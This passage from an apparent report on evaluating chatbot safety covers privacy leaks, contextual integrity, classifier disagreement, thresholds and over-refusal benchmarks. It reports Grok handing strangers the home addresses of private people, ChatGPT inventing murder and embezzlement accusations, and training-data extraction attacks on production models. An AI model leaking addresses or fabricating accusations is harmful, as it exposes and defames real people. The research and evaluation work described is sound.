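| Invention | Misinformation | Hallucination | Confabulation | 3.1 |

Restricting the category to correct inferences makes sense for sorting risks, but incorrect inferences can cause the same harm. If a chatbot tells an employer that a job applicant is probably gay, the applicant may face discrimination whether the guess is right or wrong. The applicant would also have to confirm or deny something private to complain under the right heading.

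AILuminate also has a privacy category. For Llama Guard 3, which is aligned with MLCommons' hazard categories, Meta defines a privacy violation as revealing sensitive, non-public personal information that could threaten someone's physical, digital or financial security. This definition rightly excludes a restaurant's address, but the benchmark's method gives little help in establishing whether information is public. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the benchmark records a system's responses and has evaluator models judge them. If a response contains a plausible home address, an evaluator may be unable to determine whether it is public, private or fictional.

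### Who may receive what

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why the recipient matters. On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

Later versions of the theory describe each flow with five parameters. Here they are for text E.

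| Parameter | The customer asks | A stranger asks |
|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The shop's chatbot | The shop's chatbot |
| Recipient | The customer | The stranger |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Condition on sharing | Customers may check their own records | The shop may use the address only for deliveries |

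The text is identical in both columns. A courier could also receive it without breaking the condition in the last column, because the shop needs someone to make the delivery. The courier would break that condition by passing the address to a friend.

This theory also explains why "the information was already public" is a weak defence. A neighbour knows where someone lives, and an old directory may list the address, but that doesn't mean a chatbot should give it to anyone who types a name. A chatbot can also combine details from several places into a profile that none of them contained.

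The theory is harder to apply where people disagree about the proper flow of information. Reporters may want to publish a politician's medical records because voters have an interest in them, while the politician objects that the records should stay with doctors. Established norms can also be bad, such as one that lets a company hide its accidents from the public. Nissenbaum treats them as a starting point that people can challenge. A developer still has to choose a product's rules, because the five parameters only identify what those rules must include.

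Toxicity can also depend on context, as with reclaimed slurs, but readers can judge most abuse from the conversation alone, even if they disagree about it. For E, two readers could agree on the meaning and tone of every sentence and still not know whether the chatbot leaked anything.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives out 1,000 addresses in a month, 990 to the right customers and 10 to strangers who pretended to be them and asked in the same words. A classifier that reads only the conversations can't tell the two groups apart, whatever its threshold. If it flags all 1,000 replies, it catches every leak, but only 1% of its flags are right. If it flags none, it misses every leak. If it flags some at random, about 1% of its flags will still be right. A system that records who has logged in could separate the two groups.

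### Testing for memorised data

Researchers test for memorisation by having a model generate a lot of text and comparing it with known training data. The best-known early study is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021). They selected 1,800 passages of GPT-2's output that seemed likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604, about a third, came from its training data. Because of how they chose the passages, that share is not the rate at which GPT-2 repeats its training data in ordinary use. Of the 604 passages, 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

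Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that safety training had not removed the problem. They spent about $200 to recover over 10,000 distinct training passages from the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. HackerDNA notes that OWASP still cites this result in its 2026 edition, though the model is now several generations old.

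Recent studies have looked mostly at books, because researchers can check the output against a published text and because copyright holders are suing. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the books tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) reports recovering about 77% of the Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

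These figures don't measure how likely a current chatbot is to reveal an address. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a famous novel appears on the web in many copies, while a private address may appear only once. The studies do show that a model can hold long passages that it rarely produces in normal conversation, so their absence in ordinary use is weak evidence that the model doesn't hold them.

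The number of attempts also affects the result, as it does for toxicity. If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a memorised address in each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of revealing it. Testers who report that a model "did not leak" should therefore state how many times they tried. One leak may be enough to expose a secret, because the person who obtains it can pass it on, whereas a rare insult harms only the users who see it.

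### Detectors and planted records

Pattern detectors are the simplest way to look for personal data in a model's output. Email addresses and payment card numbers have recognisable forms, and the last digit of a card number must also match a calculation on the others. A random string of digits passes this check only one time in ten. Names and street addresses are less regular, so tools such as Microsoft's Presidio add entity recognition, in which a model labels words as people, places or organisations.

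Both methods detect the type of information and ignore the other four parameters, so they flag a restaurant's address and the user's own phone number. They may also miss a sensitive fact with no fixed form, such as a remark that a colleague has started dialysis. A high detection rate on a test set of card numbers is little evidence that a method would catch such remarks.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by planting invented records. They might give a shop's chatbot 100 fictional customers, then ask for each address once as that customer and once as somebody else. Since they wrote the records, they know where every address came from and who may receive it. They should report both how often the chatbot leaks an address to the wrong person and how often it refuses the right one, because a chatbot that refuses everybody has no leaks but is useless for checking deliveries.

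GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* recommends measuring inference by counting how many sensitive attributes an adversary model correctly deduces from a text. Comparing the results across demographic groups can show whether some people are easier to profile than others. Testers have to know the true attributes to score the deductions, so they must either collect sensitive facts about real people or invent people, whose writing may contain unrealistically clear clues.

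### Testing whether a model can keep a secret

Other tests check whether a model given private information in one setting reveals it inappropriately in another. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents such a benchmark, based on Nissenbaum's theory. In 39% of cases, GPT-4 revealed private information where people would not, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

Models may also disclose sensitive information even when they can correctly identify, if asked, that sharing it would be unacceptable. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues gave models tasks such as writing an email with access to someone's messages and notes. The models did better when asked whether sharing a fact would be acceptable than when they had to write the message, so a multiple-choice test would have overstated how well they protect privacy. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4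 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

Long-term memory adds to the problem because a chatbot may mention a user's medical history in a letter to the user's bank. *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests for this with invented user profiles. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of private attributes at least once after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The share reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Models that leaked less often also tended to leave out facts that the task required.

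These rates come from situations designed to elicit leaks, so they probably overstate how often leaks occur in typical conversations. They also depend on the researchers' view of which information flows are acceptable. The GPT-5 result is still useful because leaks accumulated with use even though the model and the profiles stayed the same. A test of one reply per user would have missed most of them.

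### Doxxing

Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, usually so that others can harass or frighten them. The threat that includes a person's address (F) combines doxxing with open abuse. A toxicity classifier should catch the threat, and a detector of personal data should catch the address.

It still matters to look for both. If a developer trained the chatbot to be polite, it might drop the threat and keep the address, which turns F into E. The output would score better on a toxicity benchmark, but the person's address would be just as exposed. If the developer removed the address instead, the victim would still receive a threat.

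A chatbot can also dox someone without using a hostile word. In December 2025, the news site Futurism reported that it had given Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok readily supplied a correct current home address for ten of them and an out-of-date one for seven more. Rival chatbots refused such requests. The test was small and covered only one version of Grok, but it is the most direct evidence that a widely used chatbot has given ordinary people's addresses to strangers.

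The effort needed to find someone's address helps protect them, even when the address isn't secret. PromptRiskDB's *Risks to privacy* warns that language models may make the search for sensitive data more efficient. A person who wouldn't spend an evening comparing directories might still ask a model one question in anger. Grok could therefore have weakened this protection even if the addresses were already online and a search engine would have found them.

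The remedy for disclosing sensitive information depends on where the chatbot got it. If a chatbot finds an address through a web search, the developer has to limit what the chatbot searches for or repeats, because deleting the address from the training data would not prevent the disclosure. If the address comes from a company's files, the company can stop the chatbot from opening records that the user is not allowed to see. OWASP recommends giving each user and process access only to the data they need. It also suggests instructing the model not to return certain types of data, but warns that the model may not always follow the instruction.

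### Outing and defamation

Outing someone means revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. A sentence that does this, or that reveals a person's illness, may be true, polite and even sympathetic. In the passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Risk area 2*, Weidinger's group notes that private information can cause harm even when it is true and when the user has made no mistake, for example if it reveals a diagnosis.

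A hate-speech classifier is a poor safeguard against disclosing sensitive information. "He is gay" expresses no hatred, and developers have worked for years to stop classifiers from treating the word "gay" as abuse. A classifier that flagged the sentence would also flag people describing themselves or their partners. A safeguard should instead consider whether the person agreed to this recipient learning the information.

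Some disclosures of sensitive information are classified under harms other than privacy. IBM's copy of the AILuminate categories lists sharing sexually intimate content without consent under sex-related crimes. A company that looked only at its chatbot's privacy results would miss how it handles requests to do this.

Defamation differs from disclosure because it concerns damaging falsehoods. The most damaging part of ChatGPT's story about the Norwegian father was the false claim that he had committed murder. A privacy filter that removed his home town would have left that accusation in place. An evaluator has to check the claim against reliable sources, which may not exist for a private person.

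The law may also consider facts that can't be established from the text alone, such as how the reader understood it. ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected his claim, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it.

| Problem | What an evaluator needs besides the text |
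|---|---|
| Insult or threat | Often nothing, sometimes the conversation |
| Leaked address | The source, the recipient and the recipient's permissions |
| Outing | Whether the statement is true and whether the person consented |
| Defamation | Whether the claim is false; for a legal finding, also fault and the effect on reputation |

### What a privacy category can detect

Some safety classifiers have a category for personal information, though ShieldGemma doesn't. Classifiers with this category can detect many problems even without access records. They can flag an explicit request, such as one for the new address of an ex-partner who has cut off contact. They can also flag a reply that lists someone's identity number, bank details and medical history together, which few legitimate answers would do, or one that states that its information comes from another customer's file.

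The chatbot can't verify that the person asking is the customer, that the subject agreed or that the address is real. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* says the core problem is that a model can't distinguish public data from confidential information. This is right about an unlabelled address, but too sweeping if it means that no model can follow a label saying "confidential". A classifier that reads the finished reply can't tell whether an unlabelled address is confidential either.

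A developer can supply the missing facts by having the system attach to every retrieved record a list of who may see it. Ordinary software could compare that list with the user's login before the model receives the text, without having to judge language. The developer can then use the classifier mainly for what the access rules can't cover, such as memorised data, inferences and personal details that a user has typed about somebody else.

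False alarms also cause problems. A user who asks for help with a letter to a landlord needs a reply with two addresses in it. If the classifier blocks every reply containing an address, the developer may turn the category off and lose its protection in clearer cases. Masking only the addresses would do less damage but would still spoil the letter.

### The privacy cost of judging abuse in context

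Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective to use information about speakers and targets, which is itself personal data. They acknowledge that holding more of it would increase the risk to the people whom a leak would harm most.

When a gay user uses a slur affectionately, a classifier might need a record of the user's sexual orientation to recognise the use as reclaimed. If the service keeps that record with the message to avoid moderating the user unfairly, it creates a file that could out them. The service could guess the orientation from earlier messages instead of asking, but MIT's subdomain 2.1 lists that kind of inference as a privacy risk. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend publishing details about annotators so that outsiders can trace bias, but those details could expose the annotators in a similar way.

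Hartmann and colleagues limited this risk by leaving the texts out of their archive of Perspective scores, but they concede that the record identifiers may still lead to material elsewhere. They also sensibly propose that a classifier should report when it lacks context, instead of scoring the text as if context made no difference.

A chatbot already has the current conversation, so letting the classifier process it briefly and then discarding it adds little privacy risk. This context is enough to recognise many quotations and replies to abuse. A permanent profile of each user's ethnicity, religion and sexuality carries much more risk and would help mainly with reclaimed language. For reclaimed language, it seems better to let users explain themselves in an appeal. Appeals burden the people whom classifiers already flag unfairly, so they work only if a person reads them quickly and the company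 deletes the explanations afterwards.

### One category of unsafe output, or two

There is a good case for treating toxic replies and leaks together when a system has to act. If a reply contains both a threat and a disclosure, deciding which it mainly is doesn't help the user about to receive it. One rule can block the reply, and one team can respond. A combined category also makes it less likely that two teams each assume the other is handling doxxing.

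The case is much weaker for measurement. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 10 are toxic and 30 others leak data. An evaluator that reads only the text finds all the toxic replies but just 6 of the leaks, so it reports an unsafe rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 4%. If the developer then halves the number of toxic replies, the reported rate falls by almost a third, to 1.1%. The true rate falls only to 3.5%, and the evaluator misses 24 of the 35 remaining failures.

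Toxic output and leaks also call for different responses. A developer can respond to insults by retraining the model or changing its instructions. After a leak, a company has to find out where the data came from, who received it and whether other users can still obtain it. European data protection law may also require the company to notify the authorities within 72 hours, which it does not require for insults alone.

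Companies can therefore use one blocking rule and still record the reasons separately, counting F under both. They can measure toxicity by reading replies, but they should use planted records and access logs to measure disclosure, and include searches and messages to other software as well as the replies users see.

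## Why evaluations of the same text disagree

Five of the definitions described so far lead to different verdicts on the seven example texts. The verdicts in the table come from reading the written definitions, not from running a classifier. They assume the address in E and F isn't public and the reader has no right to it. "Arguable" means careful readers of the definition could disagree.

| Text | Perspective toxicity | IBM toxic output | ShieldGemma's six policies | AILuminate | OWASP disclosure |
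|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly swearing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B: polite slight on an ethnic group | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: insult to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D: gentle encouragement to self-harm | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E: leaked home address | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| F: threat that includes the address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
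| G: slur quoted to condemn it | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |
| **Clear violations** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Including arguable ones** | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would flag between two and six of these texts, depending on its definition. Only F meets all five definitions. Perspective's and OWASP's definitions each clearly cover two texts but share only F, so equal totals don't mean that definitions agree.

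Real classifiers also make errors, so when two of them disagree, the cause may be the definition, the classifier or both.

### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and usually a call for harm or exclusion. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

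The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943. Across all seven systems, attacks on people for their sexual orientation averaged 0.822, while attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists averaged 0.500.

These scores are not all on the same scale. Perspective returns a toxicity score, the moderation services return their confidence in a violation, and the general models were prompted to rate each sentence. The moderation services also use different cut-offs. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the services' yes-or-no results that OpenAI's flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's service would flag it.

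The researchers gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see what definition each model applied. The study is good evidence that these unstated definitions vary, but it can't show how much the models would disagree under a shared one. Many of the groups, such as people with a certain political ideology, also fall outside common definitions of hate speech, so some disagreement was to be expected.

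The systems differed more clearly in principle on positive sentences. When a sentence called the targets of a racial slur "great people", Claude gave it a high score and OpenAI's service gave it a low one. Claude seems to have treated the slur as harmful in itself, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly message. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count such high scores as false positives, but a company that prohibits praise of extremists would count them as correct.

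### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time, even if they flag different texts. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two classifiers each flag a random 5% of texts, they agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0.

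*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers on the same benchmark material. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.20. Perspective and a classifier called Longformer had a kappa of 0.002 on one benchmark, which is practically no agreement beyond chance. The highest kappa, 0.384, was between Longformer and a classifier based on Llama 2. The paper suggests that such pairs agree because their training data or design is similar. These two may also agree because both test whether a reply is harmful, while Perspective tests whether it is rude.

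Agreement also depends on the texts being judged. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the same three models judged 200 texts from each of several scenarios, and their average kappa was 0.835 in one scenario and 0.436 in another. The lower figure may partly reflect how few of the texts were unsafe, because a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when violations are rare. In *MUSE* (2026), for example, a GPT-5.2 judge and the safety classifier WildGuard agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 single replies, but their kappa was only 0.65 because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 95%.

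### OpenAI's scores of 0.790 and 0.254

A gap between two benchmark scores can have several causes besides a failure of the classifier. *ShieldGemma* compares classifiers on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which contains 1,680 web texts labelled under OpenAI's categories, and on ToxicChat, which contains prompts that people typed into a chatbot.

| System | OpenAI benchmark, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI benchmark, AU-PRC | ToxicChat, AU-PRC |
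|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Llama Guard | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.761 | 0.471 | Not given | Not given |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | Not given | Not given |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.907 | 0.782 |

Among the five systems that Google didn't build, OpenAI's service has the highest F1 on its own benchmark and the lowest on ToxicChat.

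Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts from a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna for *ToxicChat*. They took their definition of toxicity from OffensEval, a 2019 competition on detecting offensive language, which counts profanity as well as insults and threats. They labelled a prompt toxic if at least three of their four researchers agreed. They also counted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules and often contain nothing offensive. They found that 7.1% of the prompts were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. To save work, they used Perspective to dismiss prompts with very low scores, so they may have missed some politely worded toxic ones. A trial suggested that this would miss about 1 in 48 toxic prompts.

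**Definition.** Jailbreaks explain little of the low score OpenAI's service got in Lin and colleagues' test. The service has no category for jailbreaks and caught only 10.5% of them, but it caught only 11.7% of all toxic prompts, so it must have done about as badly on the others. Profanity may explain more, since the service has no category for it either, but the paper doesn't report how many of the toxic prompts were merely profane.

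**Threshold.** When OpenAI's service flagged a prompt, it was right 84.3% of the time. This high precision, combined with very low recall, suggests that its threshold was too strict for this material. The AU-PRC of 0.588 also suggests this. If F1 never exceeds f, precision at any recall r above f/2 is at most fr / (2r − f), capped at 1. With f = 0.254, the service's F1, the area under the curve can be at most about 0.32. An area of 0.588 requires an F1 of at least 0.46 at some threshold, so a better threshold might have nearly doubled the service's F1.

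This calculation assumes that both figures come from the same version of the service and the same texts, which is uncertain because Google copied the figures from other papers. The F1 scores for the five older systems match those in *WildGuard* (2024) exactly, and the AU-PRC figures match those in *Llama Guard* (2023). Google calls the F1 scores in its table "optimal", but *WildGuard* doesn't mention choosing the best threshold for each system. Google did choose the best threshold for its own models, so the comparison probably favours them. Lin and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service on ToxicChat, but reported an F1 of 0.206 rather than 0.254.

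**Text type.** ToxicChat may be harder for classifiers trained on social media, but it isn't harder for every system, since GPT-4 and WildGuard scored about the same on both benchmarks. Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on different datasets and tested it on ToxicChat. Its F1 was 72.1% after training on ToxicChat's own examples, 28.4% after training on Jigsaw's comments and 42.7% after training on six other datasets combined. But the datasets also differ in how they define toxicity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text type. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors struggled more with text from newer language models, which have larger vocabularies. This is better evidence that a text's style matters even when the task stays the same.

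The threshold probably accounts for much of the gap for OpenAI's service. Nobody has varied the definition, the text and the threshold one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. Llama Guard 2's result is even harder to explain. It scored lower on ToxicChat than the first Llama Guard, despite having more categories, and without an AU-PRC figure it isn't possible to tell whether its threshold was the cause.

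### Missing and merged categories

A classifier can't be expected to detect a kind of content it wasn't designed for. On Meta's own test set, OpenAI's moderation service had a respectable overall AU-PRC of 0.764, but it scored 0.035 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, barely better than random guessing, and 0.085 on prompts about controlled substances. Meta's classifier, *Llama Guard*, scored 0.798 and 0.944 on the same two categories, mostly because it has categories for these subjects and OpenAI's service does not.

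Researchers often avoid this problem by merging all categories into "safe" and "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) does this for classifiers that use other labels. When Meta compared classifiers overall, it counted a text as flagged if any category's score was high enough, even if that category was wrong. A classifier that labelled the gentle encouragement to self-harm (D) as sexual content would therefore count as correct.

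Merging categories makes it possible to compare classifiers with different categories, but the result is harder to interpret. If half of a test set is hate speech and a tenth is self-harm, the overall score mainly measures how well a classifier detects hate speech. A company that runs a mental health service could easily choose the wrong classifier based on that score.

One dataset can also have several sets of labels. Stepanov and Smechov report two main results for ToxicChat. WildGuard's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was 0.81 with the toxicity labels and 0.57 in a row called "safe/unsafe". For most of the larger classifiers, the figures in that row are almost identical to those for detecting jailbreaks, so both rows may use the jailbreak labels. A score identified only as "ToxicChat" could be either result.

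### Prompts, replies and partial compliance

A toxic prompt can receive a harmless reply. *Latent Safety Probes* warns against treating the detection of harmful prompts as evidence that a model behaves safely.

A classifier that does well on prompts doesn't always do well on replies. In Stepanov and Smechov's comparison, Qwen3Guard had a macro F1 of 0.91 on WildGuard's prompts and 0.69 on the replies. PolyGuard scored nearly the same on the prompts but 0.87 on the replies, so a company that tested only prompts would see little difference between the two.

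Evaluators also have to decide whether a reply is harmful if it starts to help with a harmful request and then stops, or if it gives general information but omits the dangerous details. *MUSE* compares WildGuard's verdicts on 290 replies from longer conversations with those of the GPT-5.2 judge. Agreement (kappa) was 0.28 when only full compliance counted as harmful and 0.53 when partial compliance counted too, although the replies and WildGuard's verdicts were the same in both calculations.

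### Thresholds and rare violations

A model can rank two texts correctly by harm and still label both safe. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested this with 600 pairs of cases, each pairing the same request with a safe image in one case and an unsafe image in the other. One small model gave the unsafe case a higher score in 88% of the pairs but labelled both cases correctly in only 40%. This model would do well on a test based on ranking but poorly on one based on labels.

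Even a reasonable threshold can produce a misleading toxicity rate when toxic text is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them are toxic. One classifier catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A second, stricter classifier catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Toxic replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | All flagged | Reported rate |
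|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Second classifier | 50 of 100 | About 50 of 9,900 | About 100 | About 1% |

Only 90 of the first classifier's 585 flags are correct, and the toxicity rate it reports is almost six times the true rate. The second classifier reports the right rate only because its errors cancel out. It misses half the toxic replies and wrongly flags about as many harmless ones.

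False positives can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the developer halves the number of toxic replies to 50, the first classifier flags 45 of them and about 498 harmless replies, so the reported rate falls only from 5.85% to 5.4%.

An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

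In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the evaluator believed that the false-positive rate was 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than twice the true rate of 1%. To measure a rare problem, evaluators therefore need a good estimate of the false-positive rate on the chatbot's own replies, and a benchmark with different text may not provide one.

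### Annotators and languages

Every accuracy score depends on someone's labels, and annotators disagree, partly because their beliefs differ. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. They agreed more on whether the chatbot had refused than on whether a prompt or reply was harmful. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for reply harm.

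More detailed labels can reduce agreement. For *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people judged 300 replies to prompts in Bengali. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.586 when they only had to separate safe from unsafe replies, and 0.286 when they used four classes, largely because they disagreed about which replies were harmful and which were only partly harmful. A judge based on Claude had a kappa of 0.666 with one annotator and 0.557 with the other, so the same verdicts would look better or worse depending on whose labels the researchers used.

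Scores also vary with the language of the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Training on several languages doesn't guarantee similar results in all of them. The small multilingual version of Stepanov and Smechov's classifier Opir had a macro F1 of 0.95 on WildGuard's English prompts but only 0.59 on PolyGuard's multilingual ones. The PolyGuard classifier scored about 0.90 on the English prompts and 0.91 on the multilingual ones. Its developers also wrote the multilingual prompts, which gave it an advantage, but Opir's results still show that an English score is a poor guide to performance in other languages.

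### Over-refusal tests

A classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts. Over-refusal tests check for false positives by using harmless requests that look dangerous. If a product blocks whatever its classifier flags, each false positive blocks a harmless request.

XSTest is the best-known of these tests, and the WildGuard paper lists its ten kinds of safe prompt. Some contain a word with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. Others use violent figures of speech, ask for the definition of a sensitive word, or concern historical events or the private lives of fictional characters. The training data for the WildGuard classifier includes harmless prompts that GPT-4 generated, modelled on these ten kinds.

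OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with about 80,000 prompts and a harder set of 1,000. The two tests can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Stepanov and Smechov measured how accurately four classifiers assigned prompts to categories. On XSTest, their largest model scored 0.94 and GLiGuard scored 0.83. On the main OR-Bench set, their model scored 0.50 and GLiGuard 0.73, even though they had trained theirs on harmless texts about sensitive subjects. They suspect that GLiGuard's training data included prompts similar to OR-Bench's. Its lead on that test may therefore be due more to this overlap than to a better ability to recognize harmless prompts.

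Over-refusal tests depend on definitions too. Whether a classifier should flag a request for information about a celebrity's family depends on the privacy policy, and a children's product might reasonably block a violent joke that XSTest would treat as harmless. A low score on an over-refusal test therefore needs the same scrutiny as a high toxicity rate. Reporting both kinds of error is still much better than reporting either alone, because a developer can reduce one at the expense of the other just by moving the threshold.

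### Publishing the policy with the score

Readers can interpret a score much more easily if the evaluator publishes the full policy the judge applied. Evaluators can do this without all adopting the same policy.

A shared written rule may also improve agreement. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), three models from different companies used one rubric to sort 607 replies into four classes. All three agreed on 91.1% of the replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.781. This agreement is far higher than that between the four classifiers in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, but the models and texts were different, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. The three models could also share the same mistakes.

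Meta's experiment with Llama Guard is more direct because the texts stayed the same. On OpenAI's benchmark, the classifier had an AU-PRC of 0.837 with its original policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding a few examples for each category raised the score to 0.872. The gains are modest, perhaps because the two companies' policies already overlap and the test merged all categories, but they suggest that evaluators should publish the examples in a policy prompt as well as the definitions.

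A published policy is most useful when it uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) counts any language that harms a user as toxic, and reports that its classifiers outperform those of OpenAI and Perspective by up to 28.4%. Because this definition is so broad, some of Perspective's apparent mistakes may be texts it was never meant to flag.

A common standard would make results easier to compare. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses MLCommons' categories for this reason, but notes that many organisations still use their own. Even with identical categories, two evaluators may disagree about which texts belong in each, so they would still have to publish their detailed rules.

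### Reporting by category

Separate scores for each category would have revealed at once that OpenAI's service didn't cover weapons, which its overall score of 0.764 concealed.

Most test sets contain too few examples of the rarer harms. The test that Nandwana and colleagues built for Roblox has 2,872 examples, and 1,980 of them are harmless. It has 85 examples of discrimination, slurs and hate speech, 23 of suicide and self-harm, 5 of cheating and scams, and only 1 of an intellectual property violation. With 5 examples, a single mistake changes recall by 20 percentage points. A report should therefore give the number of examples beside each score and leave out scores based on only a few.

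*xList-Hate* (2026) divides the decision further by using a checklist instead of asking a model for a single verdict on whether a text is hate speech. A checklist could have separate questions about whether a text targets a group, demeans it or calls for violence. People with different definitions could then combine the same answers in different ways. They might agree that B demeans an ethnic group and doesn't call for violence, and disagree only about whether that is enough to make it hate speech. The method can't settle disagreements over the individual questions, such as whether a joke is demeaning.

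### Relabelling shared texts

Labeling one set of texts under several policies would be the most informative way to separate differences of definition from errors. If a classifier flags a text, the labels could show that the flag is right under IBM's definition and wrong under AILuminate's. Researchers could then test every classifier against each policy on the same texts.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark that combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's benchmark, and relabels them under one set of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the remaining disputes. The shared categories remove differences between the datasets' definitions, but a company whose policy doesn't match them would have to relabel the examples.

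*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a smaller audit, which looked for examples whose original labels contradicted policies based on those of MLCommons and OpenAI. The audit found little ambiguity in a benchmark made up mostly of explicit requests for help with wrongdoing. Relabelling probably matters more for borderline texts such as A, B and G, so researchers could save money by concentrating on those.

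The original labels are worth keeping as well, because they preserve the annotators' distinctions. This is one reason Nandwana and colleagues didn't merge categories when they trained Roblox Guard. Another reason to keep them is that new labels from a language model can favour that model in later tests. *Latent Safety Probes* reduces this problem by leaving out a judge's own vote when it compares the judge with the consensus, although judges with similar training may still make the same errors.

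### Fixing versions

An evaluation is repeatable only if the classifier stays the same. Rescoring old model outputs with a newer version of Perspective changed the rankings in the HELM benchmark, and other services have changed substantially too. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, adding 69,000 synthetic training examples to an earlier version of its moderation model raised the average AU-PRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Even this improvement could mislead anyone comparing a chatbot scored before the change with one scored after it.

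Fasching and Lelkes accessed OpenAI's moderation model through the alias "omni-moderation-latest", which can point to a different model after an update. The current model also has a name that includes a date, which researchers can record instead.

The benchmark also needs a version number. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the approach of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing tool. Its contributors raise a task's version number whenever they make a change that affects results, and record the date and reason. Version numbers would help with cases like ToxicChat, where papers use different labels or parts of the data under the same name.

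Fixed versions make results repeatable but not necessarily correct. A classifier that mistakes counterspeech for hate will make the same mistake every time, and an old version will become less accurate as slang changes. Evaluators can keep the old version for comparisons over time and run a newer one beside it. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend using human labels where possible. Even a few hundred human-checked replies would help an evaluator tell whether a change in the score came from the chatbot or the classifier.
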